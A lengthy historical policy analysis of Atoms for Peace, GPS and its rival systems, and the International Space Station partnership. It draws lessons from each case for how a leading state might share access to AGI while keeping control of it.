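Atoms for Peace was an American program that gave other countries reactors, fuel and training if they promised to use them peacefully. It followed a speech by President Dwight Eisenhower in December 1953. It offered much less than the Baruch Plan had seven years earlier, because other countries would not own part of the American plants or have any say over American weapons. Dozens of governments still accepted, and today's system of nuclear inspections grew out of the program. But India used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make its first nuclear explosive, and the United States changed the terms of its fuel supply after other countries had come to depend on it.

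### The uranium bank that stayed almost empty

Eisenhower's original proposal was more ambitious than the program that followed. In the Nuclear Museum's text of the speech, he asked the governments "principally involved" to contribute uranium and fissionable material, which can sustain a chain reaction, to an international agency. Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* explains that the agency would store and guard the material, then use it in agriculture, medicine and other peaceful activities.

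Each contribution would slightly reduce the material available for bombs, because it would come out of a national stockpile. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. He also told the United Nations that the plan could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection, the issue that had stalled the 1946 talks.

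In 1954 Molotov, still the Soviet foreign minister, pointed out that reactors produce plutonium, so spreading them would also spread the means of making bombs. The Soviet Union eventually joined the negotiations anyway, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that countries did not use its assistance for military purposes.

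The agency never became the bank that Eisenhower had described. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but few countries asked for any. They could get fuel directly from Washington, often on better terms, and Washington preferred to choose its own customers. The contributions did not shrink the stockpiles either, and the American one grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

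### Reactors in exchange for promises

Most of the assistance came through agreements between two governments. Congress made these possible in 1954 by relaxing its 1946 ban on atomic cooperation. By autumn 1956, before the IAEA existed, the United States had negotiated agreements with 39 countries. It offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000, and about two dozen countries accepted. Recipients of American research reactors included Iran, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

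Other suppliers followed. The Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and finished building a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965. Governments signed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between 1950 and 2000, though a single country could sign dozens and many agreements never led to a reactor. The nonproliferation group NTI counts American agreements in force with 22 countries, as well as with Taiwan, the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear community. These agreements set the legal terms but do not themselves authorize specific shipments.

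A typical early agreement let the partner country lease a few kilograms of uranium-235 in fuel too dilute for a practical bomb. In return, the partner promised not to use the fuel for weapons and let American inspectors check. The United States kept its weapons and its enrichment technology, which raises the concentration of uranium-235 enough for reactor fuel or, if taken much further, for a bomb. The reactors that American companies sold for electricity needed enriched fuel, so buying one meant relying on a foreign supplier for decades.

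A 1957 National Security Council report, quoted in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), argued that American pre-eminence in peaceful atomic energy would help win acceptance of inspections. But nonproliferation was not the only motive. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann) compared more than 2,000 agreements and found that strategic interests explained them far better than nonproliferation did. Suppliers tended to help their allies and their enemies' enemies, and democracies tended to help other democracies.

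The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, extended the bargain to most of the world. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. The five recognized nuclear powers agreed to share peaceful technology and to negotiate towards disarmament, but did not have to open their weapons programs to inspectors.

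### India's explosion

India showed in May 1974 how weak the early promises were. Canada had agreed in 1956 to supply a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised peaceful use, but the IAEA did not yet exist and the agreements provided for no effective inspections. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and exploded it underground. The government called this a "peaceful" nuclear explosion, but Canada and the United States denied that their agreements allowed one.

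Reprocessing, the step that extracts the plutonium, had attracted little suspicion because most people then thought of it as civilian work. India had also received help before it showed much interest in explosives. The reactor could become useful for a bomb later even if nobody had planned one when it arrived.

Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, but it could not take back the reactor or what Indian engineers had learned. The United States and other exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export rules.

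### Did peaceful assistance spread the bomb?

To test whether India was an exception, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined whether countries that had received nuclear technology, materials or knowledge under more agreements were more likely to seek weapons later. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he concluded that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk.

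His 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, estimates how much each additional agreement raised the hazard of starting a weapons program, which is roughly the chance that a country without one starts it in a given year. After controlling for factors such as wealth, industry and military disputes, he estimated an increase of 11 or 12 percent, depending on which list of weapons programs he used. He estimated that each agreement raised the hazard of acquiring a bomb by 8 to 12 percent.

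Other causes mattered far more. Having a long-standing rival raised the hazard of starting a program by 751 to 868 percent, and basic industrial capacity raised it by 236 to 325 percent. Some of the results for agreements were significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than social scientists usually require.

The estimate becomes implausible when the number of agreements is large. Japan had received assistance under 122 agreements by 2000. If each one multiplied the hazard by 1.11, Japan's hazard would be hundreds of thousands of times that of an otherwise identical country with none, yet Japan has never started a weapons program according to either list. The estimate is more believable for comparing countries whose numbers of agreements differ by only a few.

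Causation could also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian nuclear help. Fuhrmann tried to account for this by modeling assistance and weapons programs together, and reports that one such test left his main result unchanged. But suppliers often chose partners for strategic reasons, and a country that shares an enemy with its supplier may want nuclear weapons whether or not it receives civilian help. His controls for rivalry and recent disputes may not fully capture these motives.

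In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig had earlier studied a narrower category, "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with bomb design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or plants for enrichment and reprocessing. He found that countries receiving it were more likely to get the bomb. Fuhrmann agreed, but still found an effect from ordinary agreements after accounting for sensitive assistance.

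Miller's 2017 study looked at power reactors instead of agreements. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programs in 0.51 percent of the years he counted, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. The difference comes from only about four programs in the first group and 11 in the second. When he counted only countries with a reactor already running, the figure was 0.17 percent, slightly below the 0.25 percent for everyone else.

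He then ran nine models, most of them controlling for other likely causes. He could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of them, and in seven the estimated effect was fewer weapons programs. With controls for wealth and industry, the broadest measure implied 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons program, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that his tests could miss a real effect because weapons programs are so rare.

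His evidence on whether countries that seek a bomb succeed is even thinner. Four of the nine countries that sought one alongside a nuclear energy program got it, compared with three of the eight that had no such program. Counting North Korea in the first group changes the rates from about 44 and 38 percent to 50 and about 29 percent. North Korea said it wanted nuclear electricity, but it kept its reactors secret for years and did not connect them to power lines.

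Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller left out research reactors, so his results do not test the kind of help India received. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Both sets of results are consistent with a modest risk from spreading knowledge and research equipment, and little or no additional risk from power plants that inspectors visit and foreign suppliers fuel. Countries sought a bomb mainly because they feared an enemy, and peaceful technology did not remove that fear.

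### The inspectors it left behind

The best argument for Atoms for Peace is that it gave outsiders a reason and a right to look inside other countries' nuclear programs. Miller thinks nuclear energy can restrain a weapons program because a country that buys reactors and fuel has regular contact with foreign companies and inspectors, who may notice something wrong. The country also has more to lose from sanctions. In 2017 only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor, while 31 had nuclear power.

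In the 1970s, Washington used this influence to try to stop sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or to add inspections to those sales, and it at least partly succeeded. Countries that tried to build a bomb without a civilian power program could be harder to catch. Iraq secretly developed enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and American intelligence underestimated the work partly because analysts expected Iraq to rely on a foreign-supplied reactor.

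No state has built a nuclear weapon while belonging to the NPT. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, using what it had learned from Soviet assistance. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975, but only nine have it today. American alliances and the expense of a weapons program surely explain part of that difference, so the inspection system can't explain all of it.

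Inspection of a country's whole nuclear program also came late, with the NPT, after many of the research reactors were already running. For most of the 1960s, IAEA rules usually covered only the reactors and material that a supplier had asked the agency to check, so a country could accept inspection of an imported reactor and build another one beside it that nobody inspected.

### Changing the terms after the sale

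Through the 1960s, countries outside the Soviet bloc that bought reactors using enriched uranium depended almost entirely on the United States for fuel. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new enrichment orders because it had already promised all of its plants' capacity. It also told dozens of foreign customers that their existing contracts were only conditional. One of them, Brazil, agreed the next year to buy reactors, enrichment technology and reprocessing technology from West Germany. The American effort to scale back that deal caused a long dispute with the West German government.

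European governments had begun joint enrichment projects before the 1974 closure, partly because they worried about relying on one American supplier. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in 1970 to develop enrichment together, which led to the company Urenco. France and several partners founded another enrichment company, Eurodif, in 1973. The closure brought these projects customers and made the case for them look stronger.

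This independence unexpectedly helped enrichment technology spread. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor to the Urenco project, copied designs for its centrifuges. Pakistan used the designs in its bomb program, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Congress changed the terms again in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. A country not recognized as a nuclear-weapon state had to accept inspections at all its nuclear facilities, including any it had built itself, or lose American nuclear exports. The law applied even to countries whose existing agreements required less.

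India's Tarapur power station became the test case. In a 1963 agreement, the United States had promised to supply fuel for its two reactors for 30 years, and India had promised to run them only on American fuel. India refused to open its other facilities to inspection, arguing that a new American law could not change the agreement. American regulators refused to license a fuel shipment in 1980, but President Carter overruled them, and the Senate let the shipment go ahead by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

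Europe had a stronger position. Euratom also refused to renegotiate its agreement quickly, but American presidents waived the requirement every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996. European countries were close allies with their own enrichment plants, so the United States would have lost influence and sales by cutting them off, without stopping their programs. India later benefited from its growing importance too. In 2008 the United States exempted it from the rule requiring inspections at all nuclear facilities, even though India had tested more bombs in 1998.

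Each use of this pressure gave customers a reason to look for other suppliers, and the pressure weakens when they switch. A policy brief from the Belfer Center, based on Miller's article, warns that the shrinking American share of the nuclear market makes it harder for Washington to enforce nonproliferation rules through trade. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) describes American requirements for nuclear cooperation as a controversial problem for the US industry that is difficult to address. One requirement is that partners give up making their own fuel. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) calls an agreement with this type of condition the "Gold Standard".

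Owning shares in a supplier did not always solve the problem either. In 1975 Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif that was supposed to entitle it to a tenth of the plant's output, but it never received any enriched uranium. This was partly because the government that took power in 1979 at first abandoned its predecessor's nuclear plans, but Iranian officials later cited Eurodif as a reason not to trust foreign suppliers.

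### What this means for selling access to AGI

Atoms for Peace is a precedent for sharing a technology while keeping control of it. Unlike the Baruch Plan, it never required the United States to hand over its own program, so its success is weak evidence of whether a leading state would do that with AGI. It does suggest that many countries, particularly those that could not build the technology themselves, would accept inspections in exchange for access without ownership. The United States' rival, the Soviet Union, helped found the IAEA but kept building bombs.

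Handing over the model weights would repeat the mistake Canada made with India's reactor. Selling access through an API would avoid that mistake, but customers can still gain some of the model's capability by training their own models on the answers they receive, a technique called distillation. Just as running a reactor produces plutonium, normal use of the service could give a customer the ingredients for a rival program.

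Withdrawal of AI access, the threat Dennis and colleagues warn about, would also take effect much faster than the withdrawal of fuel did at Tarapur. The station's operators had fuel in the reactors and time to argue about the next shipment, whereas a hospital system could lose a foreign model in minutes. Governments that could afford it would probably keep another supplier or pay for a weaker system of their own, much as European governments paid for enrichment. Since the United States and China both export AI, many governments already have a choice of suppliers that buyers of enriched uranium lacked in the 1960s.

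Publishing the conditions early would help more if they covered the points the United States and India disputed. A leading state could say which data centers inspectors may visit, including those the customer built itself, and promise not to add conditions for a fixed number of years. It would also have to say what happens if its legislature changes the law, since India had a 30-year agreement and still needed France to supply the fuel.

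## Why did others build satellite navigation when GPS was free?

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a network of satellites that the US military built and runs. A receiver anywhere on Earth can use their signals to find its position and the exact time. The United States lets anyone use GPS for free. It improved the service after other countries had come to rely on it, unlike with nuclear fuel, where it made its terms stricter. The European Union, China and India built their own systems anyway, largely because they did not want to depend on satellites that another country's military controlled.

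### From a military system to a free service

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House (1983) offered civilian aircraft the use of GPS once it became operational, which it expected in 1988. The offer covered only aircraft and did not mention price, though people often describe it as the moment when Reagan gave GPS to the world. Nextgov's *How a 1983 Plane Crash Helped Speed Up Civilian Use of GPS* (2014) describes the administration as having sped up civilian use. The full set of satellites was not operational until 1995.

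The Air Force also made the civilian signal less accurate on purpose, through a feature called Selective Availability (SA). It reduced civilian accuracy to about 100 meters, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007), while American forces received an accurate signal. Civilians got around this with ground stations at known positions, which measured the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran such a network, accurate to 1–3 meters, which corrected the errors the Air Force was adding.

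The Clinton White House promised in its *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) to provide the civilian service continuously and worldwide with no direct charge, and to stop using Selective Availability (SA) within a decade. It also promised to promote GPS as an international standard and consult foreign governments, but American commanders would keep control. Congress put the commitment to free service into law in the 1998 National Defense Authorization Act, according to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. Another provision, *Promotion of United States Global Positioning System standards* in the U.S. Code, encourages the president to make agreements on GPS with foreign governments.

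Clinton ended SA at midnight on 1 May 2000, well before his deadline. Civilian accuracy improved to 10–20 meters or better without any change to existing receivers, according to *Selective Availability* on the government's GPS website. Defense Secretary William Cohen had concluded that SA had little military value, since the Pentagon could block GPS signals in a particular region instead. Clinton's advisers Samuel Berger and Neal Lane gave him another reason in a secret memo, which the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) has since released. European governments were considering their own system, Galileo, and the advisers wrote, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development."

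Clinton also ordered the Pentagon to do nothing that would prevent it from reactivating SA. Berger and Lane thought SA would be expensive to remove and might be useful against an unexpected threat. Civilian users therefore had to rely on the government's statement that it had no intention of using SA again. The government kept its word even when it had some reason not to, reaffirming the policy six days after the September 11 attacks and saying at the start of the Iraq war that civilian GPS would remain available.

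In July 2007 an advisory board with members from India, Japan, Britain and several other countries urged Washington to give up Selective Availability. That September the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) announced that President George W. Bush had agreed to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) explains that this would remove a source of uncertainty for civilian users.

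Leaving SA off new satellites built the promise into the hardware, an approach that some people also propose for AI. A president can cancel a predecessor's policy in a day, but restoring SA on these satellites would mean building and launching replacements, which would take years and which other countries would notice. However, the decision ruled out only one way of breaking the promise. Satellites already in orbit kept SA, and the United States could still jam civilian signals in a war zone or stop broadcasting them.

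### What Europe asked for

The European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed a European role in satellite navigation in 1994. Four years later it explored building the next system jointly with the United States. According to its paper *Galileo* (1999), the Commission wanted firm guarantees against disruption, a part in designing and operating the system, a full role in controlling it, and a fair chance for European companies to compete.

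Over three rounds of talks in 1998, the United States refused to share ownership or control of the 24 main GPS satellites, mainly for military reasons. If Europe accepted GPS as the global standard, the United States was willing to consider giving it some role in modernizing GPS and running its civilian side. Under this offer, the United States would also state its intention to keep the signal free, end SA, and give an agreed period of notice before withdrawing the signal. The 1996 policy already included the free signal and the end of SA, so the offer mainly added the notice period and the limited role.

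The Commission decided that free access to GPS was not enough. It worried about relying on a foreign system for services that people's safety depended on, and feared that the United States might start charging once Europe had no alternative. It also expected the world market to reach €40 billion by 2005 and wanted a share for European companies. A Commission note in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002) gives an example of how expensive dependence could be. One American company refused to sell the decoding chips for military receivers separately and would sell only complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price.

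Independence from GPS also proved expensive. In 1999 the Commission estimated that Galileo would cost €2.2–2.9 billion. It hoped private investors would pay much of this, but negotiations with them failed in 2007. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) found that development was five years behind schedule and that the estimated cost of that phase had almost doubled, from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion. Member states had delayed decisions in order to protect their own industries.

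The EU then took over ownership and budgeted another €3.4 billion for 2008–2013, according to Via Satellite's *EC Finds Galileo Project Over Budget Behind Schedule and Unprofitable* (2010). French auditors later expected Galileo to cost about $11 billion in total, according to ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget*. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, 22 years after the Commission's proposal. MacAskill and Belfield worry about similar delays in an international AGI project, although a European AGI project would have no American partner to speed it up or slow it down.

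### American pressure and the 2004 agreement

In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, wrote to European defense ministers about Galileo. The United States was planning a new military signal, M-code, and Europe wanted to broadcast an encrypted service for police, emergency services and other government users in the same frequency band. The Pentagon wanted to be able to jam every other navigation signal in a war while its own forces kept using M-code. If the two signals overlapped, it could not jam Europe's without disrupting its own.

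The letter was dated six days before EU transport ministers met and failed to agree on Galileo, according to AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). Loyola de Palacio, the EU commissioner responsible for Galileo, complained of growing American pressure. Commission officials suspected that Washington mainly wanted to protect its monopoly on secure navigation. French President Jacques Chirac warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned Galileo, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*.

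The technical problem was real. The Commission did not deny it but argued that encryption and strict access control would keep hostile users off the service, and that engineers could design the signals to avoid interference. However, the letter's timing made it easier for Galileo's supporters to argue that Europe depended too much on the United States. In March 2002 the transport ministers approved the project's development.

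The two sides settled the dispute in June 2004. Under the *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2011), the two systems must not interfere with each other, and civilian receivers should be able to combine their signals as far as possible. The two sides also chose a common signal design for Galileo's open service and the future civilian signal on GPS III. The rule against interference does not apply in areas of military operations, and either side may restrict access for reasons of national security. The agreement took effect on 12 December 2011 (United Nations Treaty Series, 2015).

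Under their agreement, the United States and Europe each kept control of their own satellites. If either wants to change its agreed signals, it must notify the other, which has three months to raise concerns about security or interference. If it raises any, the two must consult. Europe thus gained a small formal say over changes to GPS after committing money to its own system, Galileo. It still could not stop the United States from switching GPS off, but it would have Galileo if that happened.

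### The Soviet Union, China and India

The Soviet Union launched its first GLONASS satellite in October 1982 to serve its own military, almost a year before Reagan offered free civilian GPS, so Russia's system was not a response to that offer. In 1998 Russia offered Europe joint ownership and management of a civilian system based on GLONASS, the kind of partnership that Washington had refused. The European Commission thought that Russian experience and radio frequencies could save time, but it preferred a new system that Russia could join, and the European and Russian systems stayed separate. Russia probably offered more than the United States because it needed a partner to pay for its system and the United States did not.

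China approved its own system, BeiDou, in 1994. According to China Daily (2022), China completed the first stage in 2000, the second in 2012 and the global system in 2020. The government's stated reasons are national security and economic development. Press reports put the cost at around $10 billion, though what that includes is unclear.

BeiDou already had official approval before the Taiwan Strait crisis of March 1996, so the crisis could have made the project more urgent but could not have started it, as a popular story claims. During the crisis, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. According to the story, the Chinese military lost track of some of the missiles because the Americans had cut off or altered GPS. Selective Availability (SA), the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, cannot explain the lost missiles,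 since the US government's GPS website says that SA affected the whole world and could not be applied to one region. American forces might have jammed the signal instead, but that would need separate evidence.

India has a similar story about the 1999 Kargil war, which it fought against Pakistan in Kashmir. According to the usual version, which relies mostly on later recollections and press accounts, the United States refused India's request for GPS data on the area. Anyone with a receiver could already use the civilian signal, with errors of up to 100 meters, so any refusal more likely concerned the accurate military signal. In that case, India would have kept the access it had but been denied more accurate positioning. India did not approve its own system until 2006.

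That system, now called NavIC, serves India and an area extending about 1,500 kilometers beyond its borders. India said it wanted a navigation service under its own control. It launched the last of the original seven satellites in 2016. The initial budget was about 14 billion rupees (roughly $200 million), far less than Galileo's because NavIC covers only one region. Atomic clocks on several of the satellites failed, so the service has not been fully reliable.

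Even if both stories are false, military planners in Beijing and Delhi had reason to worry that the United States could cut off their access to GPS. When Clinton ended SA, he announced in his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) that the United States had demonstrated it could deny GPS to a region when its national security was threatened.

### Did free access fail?

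If free GPS was meant to dissuade other powers from building their own systems, it failed. Europe went ahead even after Washington stopped degrading the civilian signal, because the United States could still turn it off. China and India had the same problem. The European Commission's 1999 proposal also listed several motives that a better free service could not have satisfied, including a share of the industry and control over services that Europe's safety depended on.

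If the United States made GPS free so that it would become the world's standard, the policy succeeded. Most countries never built their own system. Japan recognized GPS as a global standard in a joint statement with the United States, and later launched satellites that mainly supplement GPS over its region. People in Europe, China and India still use GPS, because most smartphones combine signals from several systems. The extra satellites are especially useful among tall buildings. China says it wants BeiDou to work with other systems, according to Xinhua's *China releases white paper on BDS, outlines development in new era* (2022).

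This failure matters more for the build-first route. An offer of access to AGI would need to persuade the few states that could build their own, and states of that kind built their own satellite navigation even though GPS was free.

Access to another country's AI would be even less reassuring than free GPS. A GPS receiver only receives signals, so the United States does not know who is using the civilian signal and cannot cut off one user while serving the person beside them. An AI supplier can identify its users and cut off individual ones through its API. AI is also harder to give away, because every answer takes computing power that somebody has to pay for, while an extra GPS user costs the United States nothing.

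Other features favor the more optimistic reading. An AGI project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by Belfield's estimate. That is many times what Europe spent on Galileo, so fewer governments could afford to build an alternative. Customers can also use several AI models side by side, much as a phone uses several satellite systems, and common technical standards would make it easier to switch between them.

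GPS could succeed as a standard even though other countries built rivals, because a second navigation system does not harm users of the first. A second AGI project, however, could restart the race that the offer of international ownership was meant to end. If China, for example, decided it needed its own system, the leading state might fail to prevent that race even if it kept most of the world's customers.

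## How did Russia join an American space station program?

In 1998, while the United States was refusing to share ownership of GPS, it began assembling a space station with Russia. The International Space Station (ISS) is a laboratory that orbits about 250 miles above the Earth, and astronauts have lived on it continuously since November 2000. It began as an American project, which Ronald Reagan invited allies to join in 1984. Europe, Japan and Canada signed an agreement in 1988. Russia accepted an invitation in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and all the partners signed a new agreement in 1998.

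This offer gave Russia, a former rival, a real ownership stake, and Russia accepted. But when the United States made the offer, the station was still a plan that was over budget and close to cancellation. Russia therefore had much more bargaining power than it would have had joining a finished project.

### Reagan's invitation to allies

In his State of the Union address in January 1984, Reagan told NASA to build a permanently occupied station within a decade and invited other countries to join. *Together in Orbit* (Logsdon, 1998) describes how Pentagon officials, worried about losing technology, had blocked the export licenses that American companies needed to exchange even basic information with European firms. NASA therefore played down foreign participation while it sought approval for the station, and the model it showed Reagan in December 1983 had no foreign parts. A small group of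 senior officials decided to invite other countries only a week before the speech, and drafted the invitation that evening without a formal study of the risks.

NASA's administrator, James Beggs, then toured allied capitals. He said that the United States would build a complete $8 billion station by itself, and that partners could make it larger and more capable. He hoped each would spend the equivalent of 10 to 20 percent of its space budget on the project for ten years. The previous summer he had told a symposium that countries that joined would be spending their money with the United States "rather than competing with us".

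European officials had reason to be careful. In the early 1970s Europe spent about $20 million studying what it could contribute to the Space Shuttle, and came to prefer building a "tug" to move satellites into higher orbits. NASA rejected the tug, partly because it did not want the Shuttle to depend on foreign parts, and Europe built a laboratory for the Shuttle's cargo bay instead. According to Smithsonian Magazine, some people in the European space community later called the partnership a "stupid" mistake that had weakened Europe's independence.

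The allies accepted in principle in 1985 but took three more years to agree on terms. Japan, Canada and nine European countries promised to supply $8 billion worth of hardware at their own expense, according to *Space Stations* (Smith, 2006), a briefing for Congress.

### Why Washington wanted Russia

By 1993 NASA's estimate of the cost of building the station had risen from $8 billion to $30 billion, plus $60 billion to run it for 30 years. Congress had provided $11.4 billion. NASA had spent most of that on designing and redesigning the station and had not launched any part of it. In June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep the program.

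Russia had experience with space stations that NASA lacked. The Soviet Union had launched the first space station in 1971, and crews had lived on its latest one, Mir, without a break since 1989. Russia was also very short of money, and its space officials had suggested merging the two countries' station programs.

On 2 September 1993 the White House announced a preliminary agreement with Russia to build a joint station. Five days later NASA presented a cheaper American design that it had been working on since the spring, which would have used some Russian hardware but did not make Russia a partner. NASA expected the joint station to have 25 percent more usable space than that design, hold six people instead of four, and be ready a year sooner. It also expected the joint station to cost $17.4 billion to build, $2 billion less than the American design.

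Bringing in Russia probably never saved NASA money. Congress's auditors calculated that working with Russia would cost NASA $1.8 billion, almost as much as it was supposed to save, and in 1998 a NASA official conceded that the partnership had added $1 billion to the station's cost. The political benefit was much clearer. A year after the station survived in the House by one vote, the House supported the redesigned version by a margin of more than 100. Logsdon and Millar (2001), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, credit the decision to bring in Russia for the larger margin, although members of Congress were also voting on a cheaper design.

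The Clinton administration had foreign policy reasons too. It wanted to support President Boris Yeltsin's reforms, get hard currency into the Russian economy and help Russia keep a symbol of its status as a great power. It also feared that unemployed Russian rocket engineers would work for governments that wanted missiles.

The missile problem became urgent when Russia agreed to sell India advanced rocket engines and the knowledge of how to make them. The United States accepted the engine sale but did not want Russia to share the know-how, and Russia claimed that changing the contract would cost it $400 million. Under the 1993 agreement, the United States paid Russia $400 million for space station cooperation, and Russia agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which governments limit missile exports. Smith thinks winning that commitment was a primary motive for making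 Russia a partner.

### What the United States paid for

Officially, the $400 million paid for a first phase of joint work on Mir, Russia's space station. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the plan was for at least ten Shuttle missions to the station. Nine docked with Mir, and seven American astronauts lived on the station for months at a time. The payment grew to $473 million, and by 1998 NASA had paid Russia about $800 million, including other contracts. Europe, Japan and Canada received no such payments.

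NASA also bought the station's first module, Zarya, so the United States owns it. A Russian company built the module, and Russia launched it in November 1998. The price is usually given as a little over $200 million. The space writer James Oberg argued that a sensible builder would have launched the control and living quarters first, and that Zarya's main purpose was "proper symbolism".

Russia had to pay for the living quarters, a module called Zvezda, and delivered them more than two years late. NASA spent money on a substitute control module in case Zvezda never arrived. Congress had insisted in 1993 that Russia should "enhance and not enable" the station, meaning that the station should be able to work without Russia. By Smith's account, the station did not meet that condition, because without Russia it would have had no crew quarters, no lifeboat and no means of staying in orbit.

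### Did it keep missile technology in Russia?

In December 2000, Logsdon and Millar held a workshop for specialists on Russia and security policy to judge the results of the partnership. NASA paid for the assessment but left them independent. Most participants thought the partnership had improved the behavior of Russia's space industry. The Russian Space Agency had set up an export control department and trained staff at its many companies. The Clinton administration punished ten Russian organizations for supplying technology to Iran, and neither the space agency nor any major station contractor was among them.

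This does not prove the partnership was responsible. The companies that NASA and American firms chose to work with had Western customers and more to lose, so they might have avoided Iran anyway. But one participant reported that companies left out of the American work had often turned to riskier buyers, which suggests the money mattered. Another suspected that Russian officials had exaggerated the danger of engineers leaving to attract Western funds. A third pointed out that the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old and easy to find.

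Participants were least impressed by the effect on relations between the two governments. One accurately predicted that "when the going gets tough, the influence of particular programs will be minimal".

### How the earlier partners reacted

The United States, Europe, Japan and Canada formally invited Russia to join on 6 December 1993, three months after the White House had announced its agreement with Moscow. They then had to renegotiate a treaty that was only five years old. Canada's new prime minister decided in February 1994 to pull out of the program, but later agreed to a revised role.

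Some Russians thought their country had made a bad deal. Down To Earth's *Russia's role raises hopes and fears* describes a Russian report that complained the country was selling its knowledge of space stations for $800 million after investing tens of billions of rubles in it. The report also objected that the joint station, unlike the planned successor to Mir, would not fly over all of Russia. Others suspected that the Americans would learn what they needed and then push Russia aside.

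The United States still changed its plans after the 1998 agreement. In 2001 the administration of George W. Bush indefinitely postponed the American living quarters and crew lifeboat to save money. This would have limited the crew to three people instead of seven. The partners were building laboratories and objected that a crew of three would have little time for research in them. In 2005 NASA decided it no longer needed a centrifuge and its module, which Japan was building in exchange for the launch of its own laboratory.

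The partners had little choice but to stay. By early 2004 Europe had spent about €4.1 billion and Japan about $4 billion, and their laboratories still needed a Shuttle to carry them to orbit.

### Who owns the station?

No single country owns the International Space Station. *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) explains that the negotiators had to decide whether to treat the station as one object in law, and they chose to treat it as a collection of modules. Under the partners' agreement, each partner owns the modules it provides, registers them as its own space objects, and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its citizens on board. The European countries count as one partner. The English text of the agreement is in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, under the title *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap,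 Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998).

A partner earns the right to use the station by contributing to it. The agencies' separate memoranda set the percentages:

| Partner | Main contributions | Share of laboratory use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Laboratory, most of the electricity, Shuttle flights | 97.7% of its own laboratory; 46.7% of Europe's and Japan's |
| Russia | Living quarters, engines, crew and cargo spacecraft | All of its own modules |
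| Europe | Columbus laboratory, cargo spacecraft | 51% of Columbus |
| Japan | Kibo laboratory, cargo spacecraft | 51% of Kibo |
| Canada | Robotic arm and maintenance equipment | 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese laboratories |

Outside the Russian modules, the partners divide electricity and astronauts' working time. The United States gets 76.6 percent, Japan 12.8, Europe 8.3 and Canada 2.3. Europe and Japan gave up the use of almost half of their own laboratories in return for launches, power and other services.

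The partners try to pay each other in goods and services instead of cash. Europe built two connecting modules and a windowed dome for NASA, and in exchange NASA launched Europe's Columbus laboratory and provided other services. Any partner may also barter or sell part of its allocation.

The United States has the "lead role" in overall management. It coordinates the program, sets the general safety requirements, and must agree to any addition to the station. The partners aim for consensus, but the memoranda generally let NASA's representative decide if they can't reach it. Each partner can usually decide matters that affect only its own module. MacAskill wants a similar arrangement for AGI, in which the United States would run most things day to day. The station's smaller partners, however, get their influence from owning hardware rather than from voting shares.

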